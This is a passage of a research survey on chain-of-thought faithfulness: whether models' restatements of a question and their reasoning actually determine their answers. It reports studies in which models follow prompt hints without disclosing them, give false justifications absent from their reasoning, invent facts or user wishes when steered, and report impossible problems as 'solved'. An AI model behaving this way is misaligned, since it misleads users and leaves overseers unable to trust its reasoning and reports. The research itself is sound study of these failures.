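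An experimenter with access to the thinking can keep one trace fixed and resample only what follows. The equation then holds again, with the thinking treated as part of the question. But once the model has settled on a reading in its thinking, it will seldom restate the question with a different one, so there may be no differing restatements to compare. Turning the thinking off avoids this problem but tests the model in a mode its users may not use. The same problem arises if the model writes the SQL, or anything else that fixes the reading, before the restatement.

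### Changing the model's internal state

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it, called activations. The model uses these activations when it processes later tokens. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, so an experimenter can change what the later computation receives without changing the text.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did this for reasoning steps with a known target answer. Their models answered lookup questions about invented names, which they could not have seen in training. In a made-up item of the same style, the mentor of Dax is Grunkum, the rival of Grunkum is Velp and the rival of Torlin is Mesk, and the model has to name the rival of the mentor of Dax. It writes "Step 1: Grunkum", "Step 2: Velp" and the answer, Velp. The real items required two to six such steps.

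To test step 1, the researchers make a second version of the prompt in which Dax's mentor is Torlin, so the model itself writes "Step 1: Torlin". They save the activations at that name, then return to the original prompt and use them to replace the activations at "Grunkum", leaving the written text unchanged. If the model then answers Mesk, the content at step 1 must have influenced the answer. They compare this with a text edit that replaces the written name, and with several controls. For Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, the results at their main layer were as follows.

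| What the researchers changed | Answer became the target |
|---|---|
| Written name at the stated step | 88.2% |
| Activations at the stated step | 76.9% |
| Activations at the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Activations after the model had answered | 0% |

The random-position control shows that disturbing the model seldom produces the target by accident. Patching the fact in the prompt gives a rough upper bound, because it changes the information at its source and lets the model rewrite all its steps. Patching the stated steps produced the target almost as often, so most of them carried the content the answer relied on.

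On matched items, 111 answers changed to the target only under the text edit and 14 only under the patch. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on stated steps, and that its scores are best treated as upper bounds. The gap between the two methods was widest on the easiest items, at 20.2 percentage points for items with two steps and 6.6 for items with six.

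Some of the gap may instead arise because patching is a weaker intervention. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. The text edit also succeeded more often than patching the fact itself, which suggests that patching misses some dependence. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

The model can also follow some of the edits just by copying. Judging by the number of interventions, the researchers changed the last step too, where the stated name is the answer itself. Those cases make up about a quarter of the total. A good restatement leaves the answer out, so the other three quarters are the better comparison.

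The smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached 54.8% at its best middle layer, scoring 68.4% on items with two steps but only 29.7% on those with six. So the larger model relied more on its steps here, whereas Lanham and colleagues mostly found the opposite. The tasks may explain this difference, since looking up several invented names in a row is hard without writing them down.

These are two small models from one family on an artificial task, with random sampling switched off, so neither 76.9% nor 54.8% estimates how often answers depend on restatements. Activation patching could still be applied to restatements. Those of different lengths are awkward to patch because their tokens don't line up, but some pairs differ in a single word or number. For the question about who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book, "I take this to mean the 2016 film" and "I take this to mean the 1967 film" differ only in the year.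 The experimenter could copy the activations at 1967 into the run that says 2016 and see whether the answer changes from Scarlett Johansson to Sterling Holloway. If the model had already combined the year with the words after it, the activations at those words would need patching too.

### Features shared with a direct answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervened on a different part of the process. They compared a model's activations when it answers a question outright with its activations when it answers after writing out its reasoning. A tool called a sparse autoencoder broke both sets down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers then removed the features common to both from the direct answer and measured how far the probability of that answer fell:

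Δp = P(answer | original activations) − P(answer | shared features removed)

On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the average fall was 0.51 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.64 for Qwen3-8B. Removing the same number of other features had much less effect.

In this study, as in the patching study, larger models of the same family scored higher. The results also support the distinction between agreement and dependence, because overlap between the two sets of features barely predicted how much the shared features mattered. Examples with above-average overlap were only about 8% more likely than usual to show a large effect.

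But it neither confirms nor contradicts the 76.9%, because the researchers removed features at the point where the model gives its answer rather than changing a stated step. They did this in a run with no written reasoning, and used only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers were the same. A high score shows that the two ways of answering rely on some of the same internal features, but not that the model got those features from the text. A model could therefore score highly without using the restatement at all.

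## Interpretations written after the answer is settled

A restatement can appear before the answer and still be chosen to fit it. Something in the prompt, or a habit from training, may push the model towards an answer before it writes anything. If the question is ambiguous, the model can then state whichever interpretation supports that answer.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whether "telling on people" is appropriate, and it answered no. When they altered its activations to push it towards yes, it wrote that telling on people, "also known as whistleblowing", is generally commendable, and answered yes. The phrase can mean tattling about small matters or reporting serious wrongdoing, and the model stated the reading that suited the answer it had been pushed towards.

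In ordinary use, a user's remark could push the model toward a particular answer. Suppose an analyst adds "I'd expect about $1.50" to the film request. The model might write that it will divide the average price by the average rental duration, then return $1.50. The restatement comes first and the answer agrees with it, but the model may have chosen that reading because it gives $1.50.

An experimenter could check by changing the remark to "I'd expect about $2.00" and seeing whether the stated reading changes too. Even if it does, the model may have behaved sensibly, because the figure an analyst expects is some evidence of what the analyst means. A cleaner test would use a suggestion that gives no information about what the analyst means, such as a tag in the prompt that marks $1.50 as the correct answer.

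### Answers that the prompt suggests

Turpin and colleagues used biased prompts in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). The wording of these prompts led models to biased answers, and the models' explanations did not reveal where the bias came from, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026). In many later studies, researchers likewise ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one option, and compare the two answers.

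Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, sort the results into three main groups. A model may switch to the hinted option, keep a different answer despite the hint, or give the hinted option but would have chosen it without the hint. A reader who sees only the hinted version often can't tell whether the model switched or would have given the same answer anyway.

They tried to tell these cases apart with a probe, a small statistical model that predicts a language model's behaviour from its activations. They ran it on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using only cases where the written reasoning did not mention the hint. Before the model wrote anything, the probe could predict whether it would switch about as well as GPT-5 nano could after reading all the reasoning. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so this is not a very demanding comparison.

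Hints changed more answers on common-sense questions than on algebra problems. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that hints have more influence when a question is loosely constrained. Ambiguous questions are loosely constrained, so hints may affect them more than they affect most test questions, though this study did not use ambiguous questions.

Recent models still follow hints, but the latest Claude models switch to a hinted option less often than older ones did, and less often when the hint is wrong than when it is right. They are also more likely to disclose a wrong hint they followed than a right one. Part of this difference in disclosure comes from the experiment's design, because a correct hint can only cause a switch on a question the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without using the hint. Leaving those questions out reduces the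 difference but does not remove it. For the newest models, researchers can read only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit a mention of the hint.

If the same holds for interpretations, a model would be least likely to disclose what prompted its interpretation when that interpretation is sensible. Users would also have the least reason to ask in those cases.

Training can also push a model towards a particular answer. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that when models were trained towards behaviour that conflicted with written principles they were supposed to follow, their reasoning increasingly justified that behaviour as training went on.

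### Opposite questions, same answer

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same effect without adding hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer should be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

One pair of questions asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Each question was run 200 times. The model almost always answered no to the first, which is correct. In the printed example, it gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. But it also answered no to the second in 126 of the 200 runs. There it gave the reason that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. So the model interpreted "south of" as a comparison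 of latitudes for one question and as something narrower for the other, and answered no to both.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And that lean had to be towards the wrong answer for the question the model got wrong more often.

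| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Share of those with switched arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% | 0% |

The other eight models and settings fell between 0.25% and 4.5%. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and those that reason at length before replying mostly did better. For the most faithful models, the percentages in the last column are based on very few unfaithful pairs, with seven for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with short thinking.

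Most often, the model changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates in its two replies. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that this could be innocent, since the order of the names might affect which facts the model recalls. Differences in recall can't explain the cases where the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which made up 18% of unfaithful pairs in the median model. They also found signs of a lean toward yes or no before the reasoning began. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best of many probes on the prompt's activations accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how often the model said yes to different kinds of question.

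These rates don't carry over to ambiguous questions. The researchers removed ambiguous pairs because a model could fairly answer no to both questions if it read them differently. After filtering, the range of rates across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. An annotator still judged about 2% of the remaining pairs ambiguous, so ambiguity may account for some of the lowest rates. If a question is ambiguous, a model could choose its reading to fit its answer, and this method would not catch it because both replies would be defensible.

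### Finding the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested whether a model's answer is already present in its activations before it reasons. They gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises.

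For 500 training questions of each kind, they recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations at the colon pointed in the direction w. The accuracy measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model will answer yes scores higher than a randomly chosen question it will answer no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

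A separate experiment altered the reasoning for 50 correct answers per model and task, either replacing it with "..." or making small edits so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
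| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe predicted the model's own answers, including its mistakes. Gemma 2 2B, for example, was right on only 77.2% of the anachronism questions, but the probe predicted its answers almost perfectly. Prediction was weakest on logic, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. This suggests that the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

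On anachronisms, the answer was almost perfectly predictable in advance and hardly ever changed when the reasoning was missing, but misleading reasoning changed it more than half the time. Later text can therefore change an answer even when it is settled in the sense that the model will give it if nothing interferes.

A model might choose the ratio of averages because that gives $1.50, the answer it already favours, and still switch to $2.00 when an experimenter replaces the restatement with one about daily prices. The replacement test would then show that the answer depends on the restatement, even though the model originally picked the restatement to fit the answer.

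### What happens to the reasoning when the answer is pushed

To find out whether the direction w affects the answer or merely predicts it, Cox and colleagues added it to the model's activations as the model wrote:

new activations = old activations + αw

A positive α pushes the answer towards yes and a negative α pushes it towards no, with a larger magnitude pushing harder. This technique, called steering, often reversed the answer, more often than equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to w. The difference was greatest in the larger models, which random pushes affected less.

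GPT-5 mini then classified the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 reversed answers. It labelled 47 as cases where the model had made up a false premise that supported the new answer. One of these replies called Lionel Messi a basketball player. In another 40, it labelled the premises true but the answer as not following from them. The largest group, with 108, had false premises and a conclusion that did not follow even from those. It labelled the remaining five sound, although all of the answers were wrong. When the researchers ran the same sample again, GPT-5 mini gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

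A tidy justification, like the one about whistleblowing, appeared in about a quarter of the sample. Much of the rest was closer to damaged reasoning, which became more common with stronger steering. Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the answer itself, so they may have changed some answers directly rather than by changing an earlier decision. The experiment shows that a model can adjust what it writes to fit an answer, but not how often models do so without steering.

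### Models that reason at length first

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than a random push. They suggest that in such models, more of the decision happens during reasoning.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues found more evidence of early decisions in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026). They studied whether a model will call a tool (an outside function such as a weather lookup) or reply without one. For Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision.

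At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. In one case, the user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reinterpreted the request to fit the tool, reasoning that since the user wanted the song and the function was for volume, the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

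This was typical of the decisions that steering reversed. On one benchmark, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to using a tool. In 53, the model had invented facts, default values or a wish the user had not expressed. In the other five, it noticed an obstacle and dismissed it for a weak reason. An invented wish resembles a restatement chosen to suit an answer, although here the model was deciding what to do, not which of two valid readings to take.

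A probe can also succeed because the request makes the decision easy to guess, for example when none of the tools fits. *Why2Speak* (2026) controls for this by comparing its probe with a prediction from the text alone. In its model, which could act or abstain, the text alone gave an AUC of 0.631. The probe did little better, at 0.64 to 0.68, until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but reached 0.976 at the end, so the decision apparently formed late.

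How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on the question's difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, models reached their final answer early and gained little from further reasoning. On a harder set of graduate-level science questions, they approached the answer gradually. Choosing between two readings of a short request is probably more like answering an easy question, since it requires no calculation. If so, a model would usually choose a reading early, even when working out the answer takes much longer. None of these experiments tested interpretations, though.

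### Which restatement to test

A model that reasons before replying may have already drafted the SQL for the film request and calculated $2.00 by the time it restates the request in its reply. Replacing that restatement is then a weak test of whether the answer follows it, because the model can copy the result from its reasoning.

The experimenter would replace the restatement in the reasoning where the model commits to a reading, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. Leaving the later SQL in place would have the same fault as editing the visible reply. The point where the model commits can be hard to find, because it may write "maybe they want the ratio", try it, and return to daily prices several paragraphs later.

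The restatement in a model's reasoning may also differ from the one in its visible reply. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning and visible replies of 12 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, Young searched both texts for words connected with it, such as "professor".

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
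|---|---|
| Reasoning and reply | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share with the words only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The search was crude. It missed paraphrases, and long reasoning is more likely to contain a common word such as "source" or "pattern". Many of the replies were also just a letter, and leaving the hint out of a one-letter reply is much less serious than giving a false account.

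Young found some false accounts. In a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported option B, but the hint favoured D. The reply gave D as the answer, on the grounds that these patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in the reasoning, but a reader of the reply would think it was the reason for the answer.

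Hints concern why a model chose an answer, while a restatement only has to identify what the model calculated. A reply might name the reading correctly without giving the reason for it, so Young's 55.4% does not estimate how often restatements are wrong. For a direct comparison, one group of people would identify the reading adopted in the reasoning and another would identify the reading stated in the reply, with neither group seeing the other text. The most useful cases would be those where the two readings differ, because they would show which one the answer followed. This comparison isn't possible with closed models that show only a summary of their reasoning.

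### When an accurate label is enough

A model that interprets a request silently and then reports that interpretation accurately has not deceived anyone. Nearly all the stated interpretations that Xu and colleagues scored were accurate in this sense. For a single request, an accurate report is usually all the user needs, as long as it is specific enough to rule out the other interpretation.

An accurately labeled result can still mislead a user who treats it as independent confirmation. Suppose two analysts send the film request, one mentioning that they expect $2.00 and the other $1.50. If the model picks the reading that produces each analyst's figure, both get a correct calculation with an accurate description, and both conclude that the data support them. Neither can see that the model would have produced the other figure if they had mentioned that one instead. To know whether the result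 confirms their expectation, each analyst has to know which reading the model would have picked if they hadn't mentioned a figure.

A developer may also want users to edit the stated interpretation before the model writes its query. Even if the model states its interpretation accurately, the query may not follow the edit.

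## Correct restatements that the answer ignores

A model can also restate a question correctly and then answer a different one, usually a more familiar one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, in which the number of breeding rabbits follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered puzzle, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and computed the usual sequence.

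### Familiar problems with one condition changed

The researchers wrote 164 items of this kind. They adapted 34 from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 50 from the hardest level of MATH500, a set of maths problems. The other 80 are variations on ten logic puzzles, most of them now trivial. In one, a car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, and the attendant only has to point to an empty space.

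Jang and colleagues wanted to count failures only where the model had taken in the altered condition. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and decided whether they reflected the stated conditions. The score, p-pass@1, is the accuracy over the runs that the judge accepted:

p-pass@1 = Σ p_k · 1[â_k = a_k] / Σ p_k

p_k is 1 if the judge accepted run k and 0 if it didn't. â_k is the model's answer, and a_k is the correct one. In the table, the first number in each pair is for a model that doesn't reason at length, and the second is for its reasoning counterpart.

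| Models | AIME | MATH500 | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, QwQ-32B | 59.12, 49.21 | 55.95, 47.64 | 40.90, 39.12 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 45.14, 33.25 | 50.51, 34.60 | 74.30, 38.28 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off and on | 46.17, 24.10 | 55.49, 27.49 | 74.16, 38.49 |
| DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 | 54.72, 49.09 | 60.67, 48.63 | 66.21, 51.73 |
| ChatGPT-4o, o3-mini | 38.26, 36.90 | 42.94, 49.63 | 63.63, 59.25 |
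| ChatGPT-4o, o4-mini | 38.26, 31.25 | 42.94, 39.06 | 63.63, 56.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 58.64, 50.45 | 56.61, 56.41 | 70.09, 69.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 57.80, 57.00 | 41.52, 40.38 | 79.97, 65.88 |
| GPT-4o (no counterpart) | 55.13 | 46.33 | 64.07 |

The reasoning model scored lower in all but one comparison. Many of the differences are small, and the reported margins on AIME are about seven points either way because it has only 34 items. The drop for the two Qwen3 models on the puzzles is far too large to be noise.

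Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the faulty reasoning. In "interpretation overload", the model switches between several readings of a plain condition. In "input distrust", it assumes the user made a mistake. In one case, the model treated an explicit statement that the problem was not a Tower of Hanoi problem as a typo, and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, typically the last or most prominent ones.

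The paper's introduction proposes an algorithm that restates problems automatically, but its experiments don't test one. The closest experiment adds a hint to the model's response, for example that the problem contains no typos and that the model must follow the instructions. Three such hints raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 33.25 to between 38.24 and 45.30, still far below the 75.42 it scored on the original problems without a hint.

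### What the score leaves mixed together

The judge has lenient instructions to accept a response if any part of it resembles any step of the reference solution. In a puzzle about finding the heavier coin among 12 identical coins, the first reference step only repeats that the coins are identical. A model that copied this condition and then started weighing coins would probably pass.

A model can quote a condition accurately without understanding it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models a problem about a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads lift the beam's left end, but the problem gives a gauge reading that puts this end lower than before. Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the reading accurately but took it as proof that the end had stayed in contact with the bed, when it should have concluded that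 the problem contradicts itself.

The judge reads only the first 15 paragraphs of a reply, which may include all of a short solution but only the opening of a long one. A wrong solution is less likely to resemble the reference when the judge reads all of it. On the puzzles, the judge rejected 27% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's runs but only 2% of those from QwQ-32B, whose replies are longer. Nearly all the rejected Qwen2.5 runs were wrong, so excluding them lifted its p-pass@1 slightly above QwQ's, although QwQ solved more puzzles overall (38.36% against 30.23%). The Qwen3 result doesn't depend on the judge, since thinking also cut Qwen3-32B's overall accuracy on the puzzles from 67.66% to 37.19%.

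A wrong answer counts the same whether the model solved the familiar problem or made an ordinary slip. Some answers marked wrong may be right, because two of the six sample maths items in the paper's appendix have faulty keys. One key lists x = −1 as a solution to an equation whose denominator is zero at that value. The other item is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/ghi, where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and a to f are consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) is 1/84.

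### Predicting the familiar answer

A better test is to calculate in advance the answer that the standard method would give. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with "trap" problems, which are textbook problems with one condition changed so that the standard method no longer applies. It also records whether each model solved the unaltered problem, which partly controls for competence.

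Of nine model configurations, the weakest failed 36% of the traps whose original problem it had solved, and the strongest failed 3%. The hardest traps took an approximation outside the range where it holds. In the clearest of these, seven of the nine configurations gave exactly the wrong value that was predicted, so ordinary slips can hardly explain those errors.

Other recent models also fall back on familiar answers. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 popular riddles and on versions with the trick removed. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but 50.7%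 of the altered ones, while people answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick.

The models differed a lot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually changed to the literal answer. All nine ran without extended reasoning, so this kind of error doesn't require long reasoning. Similarly, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that several models answered "switch", the solution to a classic probability problem, when the correct answer to the altered version was not to switch.

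Neither the traps nor the riddles required the model to state the altered condition before answering. They show that models have a strong tendency to give familiar solutions, but they do not measure how often this happens after a model has restated the question correctly.

### Stated methods and plans that the work departs from

Ran and colleagues also describe a case in which the stated method and the calculation differ. A problem about pollution from a chimney specified the Turner coefficients for how far the plume spreads. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5's explanation named Turner's coefficients, but its calculation used a different set, by Briggs. The researchers could see the substitution only because the model had to write code. This may not have been a bypass, though, because GPT-5.5 may not have been able to produce Turner's coefficients. Only two of 48 runs across all the models solved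 the problem. Asking for the coefficients separately would have settled whether GPT-5.5 could produce them.

Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 solvable mechanics problems and 30 near-copies, each with one change that made it impossible, and asked for a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems (30 per model). All 12 replies pointed out the flaw. Eleven then gave numbers that followed from a corrected problem, but reported the status as "solved". The mistake was in the status, and software that reads only the status would miss it.

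The older Claude Opus 4.8 came closer to ignoring what it had written. In eight replies, it stated the flaw but still reported "solved", and in five of those it gave numbers for the impossible situation, such as the forces left in a beam after a load that would have made it collapse.

In software, the written step is often a plan. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) examined systems in which one model plans a program and another writes it. In 113 failures, or 75.3% of those sampled, the plan was sound but the code didn't carry it out. Some of the coding models misunderstood phrases about quantities or positions, and others left out branches that the plan mentioned but didn't explain. Those failures look more like misreading an underspecified plan than ignoring a clear one. Similar causes could explain Saparina and Lapata's mismatched queries, where the SQL didn't implement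 the correct interpretation that preceded it.

For agents that operate a screen, *PACT* (2026) describes a way to find such cases automatically. It selects steps where the written plan matches a reference action but the action taken matches neither the plan nor the reference. For a click, the method compares the coordinates stated in the plan with those of the actual click. The same checks would work for restatements if an experimenter knew the correct answer under each reading.

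An action can also match the plan when the two are based on different views of the situation. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that when the same model both planned and acted from screenshots, the two roles often disagreed about the current state. The disagreement rate was 26.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 41.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Disagreement was common even where the actor closely followed the planner's sub-goals. Replacing the screenshots with text reduced the rates to 9.6% and 2.5%, so much of the disagreement came from reading the screen.

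### Drift back during long reasoning

A model may start by following the interpretation it restated and abandon it later. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 293 failed attempts at visual puzzles by three open-weight models. In 58 of them, the model worked out the correct solution at some point, but in 36 of those it went back to its first, wrong belief. One model calculated where a falling block would land, stated this as its conclusion, and then submitted the square it had chosen at the start. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often models that find the right solution abandon it.

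Longer reasoning often came with more mistakes. In the quarter of each model's attempts with the shortest reasoning, the model reported a detail that wasn't on the screen 58% of the time, compared with 85% in the quarter with the longest. Harder puzzles may produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so length may not be the cause.

Jang and colleagues changed the length directly by cutting Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens and making it answer. Its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33.25 to 53.66, but its score on the original problems fell from 75.42 to 31.09, so a short limit doesn't help in general. o4-mini, however, did better on the altered problems with medium reasoning effort than with low, so drift evidently isn't the main cause of error in every model.

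Drift could happen because the model makes less use of text further back. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) measured how strongly the answer attends to key findings earlier in the reasoning. As those findings moved further from the answer, attention fell by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B but only 3.3% in the larger Gemma-4-31B-it. Lower attention doesn't prove that the answer used the findings less.

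*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) sets out a way to measure drift by stopping the model at successive steps and making it answer. If π_t is the probability that the answer at step t is correct, then the drift is the expected change over the next step, given the text so far:

b_t = E[π_{t+1} − π_t | text up to step t]

For a restatement, an answer counts as correct if it is the one the stated interpretation implies. Suppose a model says it will divide the average film price by the average duration, which gives $1.50. If it answers $1.50 in 90% of runs when stopped immediately, in 60% after a page of reasoning and in 20% after two pages, the average drift is −0.3 over the first page and −0.4 over the second.

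### Default readings instead of famous puzzles

These results only partly apply to ambiguous questions. An altered puzzle has one correct reading, so a model that solves the familiar version contradicts both the question and its own restatement. With an ambiguous question, only the restatement rules out the default reading, so a model could return to it without contradicting anything the user wrote. On the other hand, a default reading of "average rental price per day" probably influences a model much less than a puzzle that appears all over the internet.

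The conflict also arises less often, because a model normally restates the reading it prefers. It could restate a less preferred reading after a user corrects it, for example. No study here measures how often a model restates a less preferred reading and then answers the preferred one.

A model that searches the web can depart from its restatement because of a document rather than a default reading. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added true documents that answered a slightly different question. In one run, an agent recognised that 325.8 was a compound's molecular weight and not the database number it needed. It then looked for a compound with that weight and returned that compound's database number. An experimenter who sees such an answer should repeat the run without the document before attributing the answer to a default reading.

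### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a model states the ratio of averages for the film request but doesn't return $1.50. It may have been unable to calculate the ratio, switched back to daily prices, or ignored the restatement, as the largest Qwen 3 model apparently ignored edited program traces. The competence control, which asks for the ratio outright, should come first. Stopping the model early works only if the calculation is short enough to do immediately. Each test needs several runs because a model can fail differently each time.

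| Cause | Symptom | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Answers $2.00 however short the reasoning | Gives $1.50 when asked for the ratio outright, but $2.00 when stopped right after the restatement |
| Inability | Answers $2.00 or a number that fits neither reading | Still fails to give $1.50 when asked for the ratio outright |
| Drift | Answers $1.50 after short reasoning and $2.00 after long reasoning | Gives $1.50 when asked outright and when stopped right after the restatement, but $2.00 when stopped later |

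## Ways to make the answer depend on the restatement

A model can bypass its restatement because it still has the original question when it answers. The most reliable fix is to withhold the question at that stage. Other methods limit how the question can influence the answer. The weakest methods leave the question available and instruct or train the model to follow the restatement.

### Answering from the rewritten question alone

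*Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) divides the work among three models. Given the request "return the rating of each hotel", the first model writes out readings such as "How many stars were assigned to each hotel?" The second adds readings that the first missed, such as "How did the customers review each hotel?" The third writes SQL for one reading at a time. It receives the database but not the original request.

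Giving the SQL model only the rewrite removes the question's direct influence on the answer, which Cole and colleagues' formula left out. The model can still fall back on the default reading if the rewrite is itself ambiguous. For example, "List each hotel's rating" doesn't specify a reading, so the model would have to choose one.

An answer can depend on the right interpretation and still be wrong. Given Ambrosia's human-written interpretations, the 32-billion-parameter SQL model produced every correct query for only 49.0% of the ambiguous questions. With interpretations from the first two models, the rate was 18.8%. A single 8-billion-parameter model prompted to write SQL straight from the request reached about 1%. A 7-billion-parameter SQL model reached 10.9%, so separating the steps probably explains only part of the gain over direct prompting.

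### What a rewrite loses

If the answering step receives only the rewrite, anything the rewrite omits is lost. Suppose an analyst asks for the average rental price per day of films released after 2005, and the rewrite specifies how to calculate the average but omits the year. The answer will follow the rewrite exactly but wrongly include films released in 2005 or earlier.

Xu and colleagues designed a method called Decide-Then-Answer. One call to the model lists the possible readings of a request and writes each as a full request with that choice settled. Up to four of these versions then get their own calls. The system runs the resulting queries, drops any that fail and shows identical results only once. The user sees one answer, with the others as alternatives. If the first call finds only one reading, one more call answers it.

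The researchers tested this on 111 of their open requests. The table shows how many received both readings. It also shows precision, the share of returned queries that were correct when the request allowed only one reading.

| Method | Sonnet 5.5: both readings | Sonnet 5.5: precision | GPT-6 Sol: both readings | GPT-6 Sol: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt asking for every reading | 64 | 94.6% | 47 | 83.3% |
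| Short rewrites, answered separately | 10 | 18.6% | 35 | 67.3% |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 78 | 96.1% | 62 | 93.7% |

The short rewrites used the prompts from *Disambiguate First Parse Later*. They did badly because these requests combine several calculations, and the short versions left out some of the requirements. On Ambrosia, the share of questions for which short rewrites found every reading was 8.3 points higher than for Decide-Then-Answer, but their precision was 19.2 points lower and they used nearly three times as many calls.

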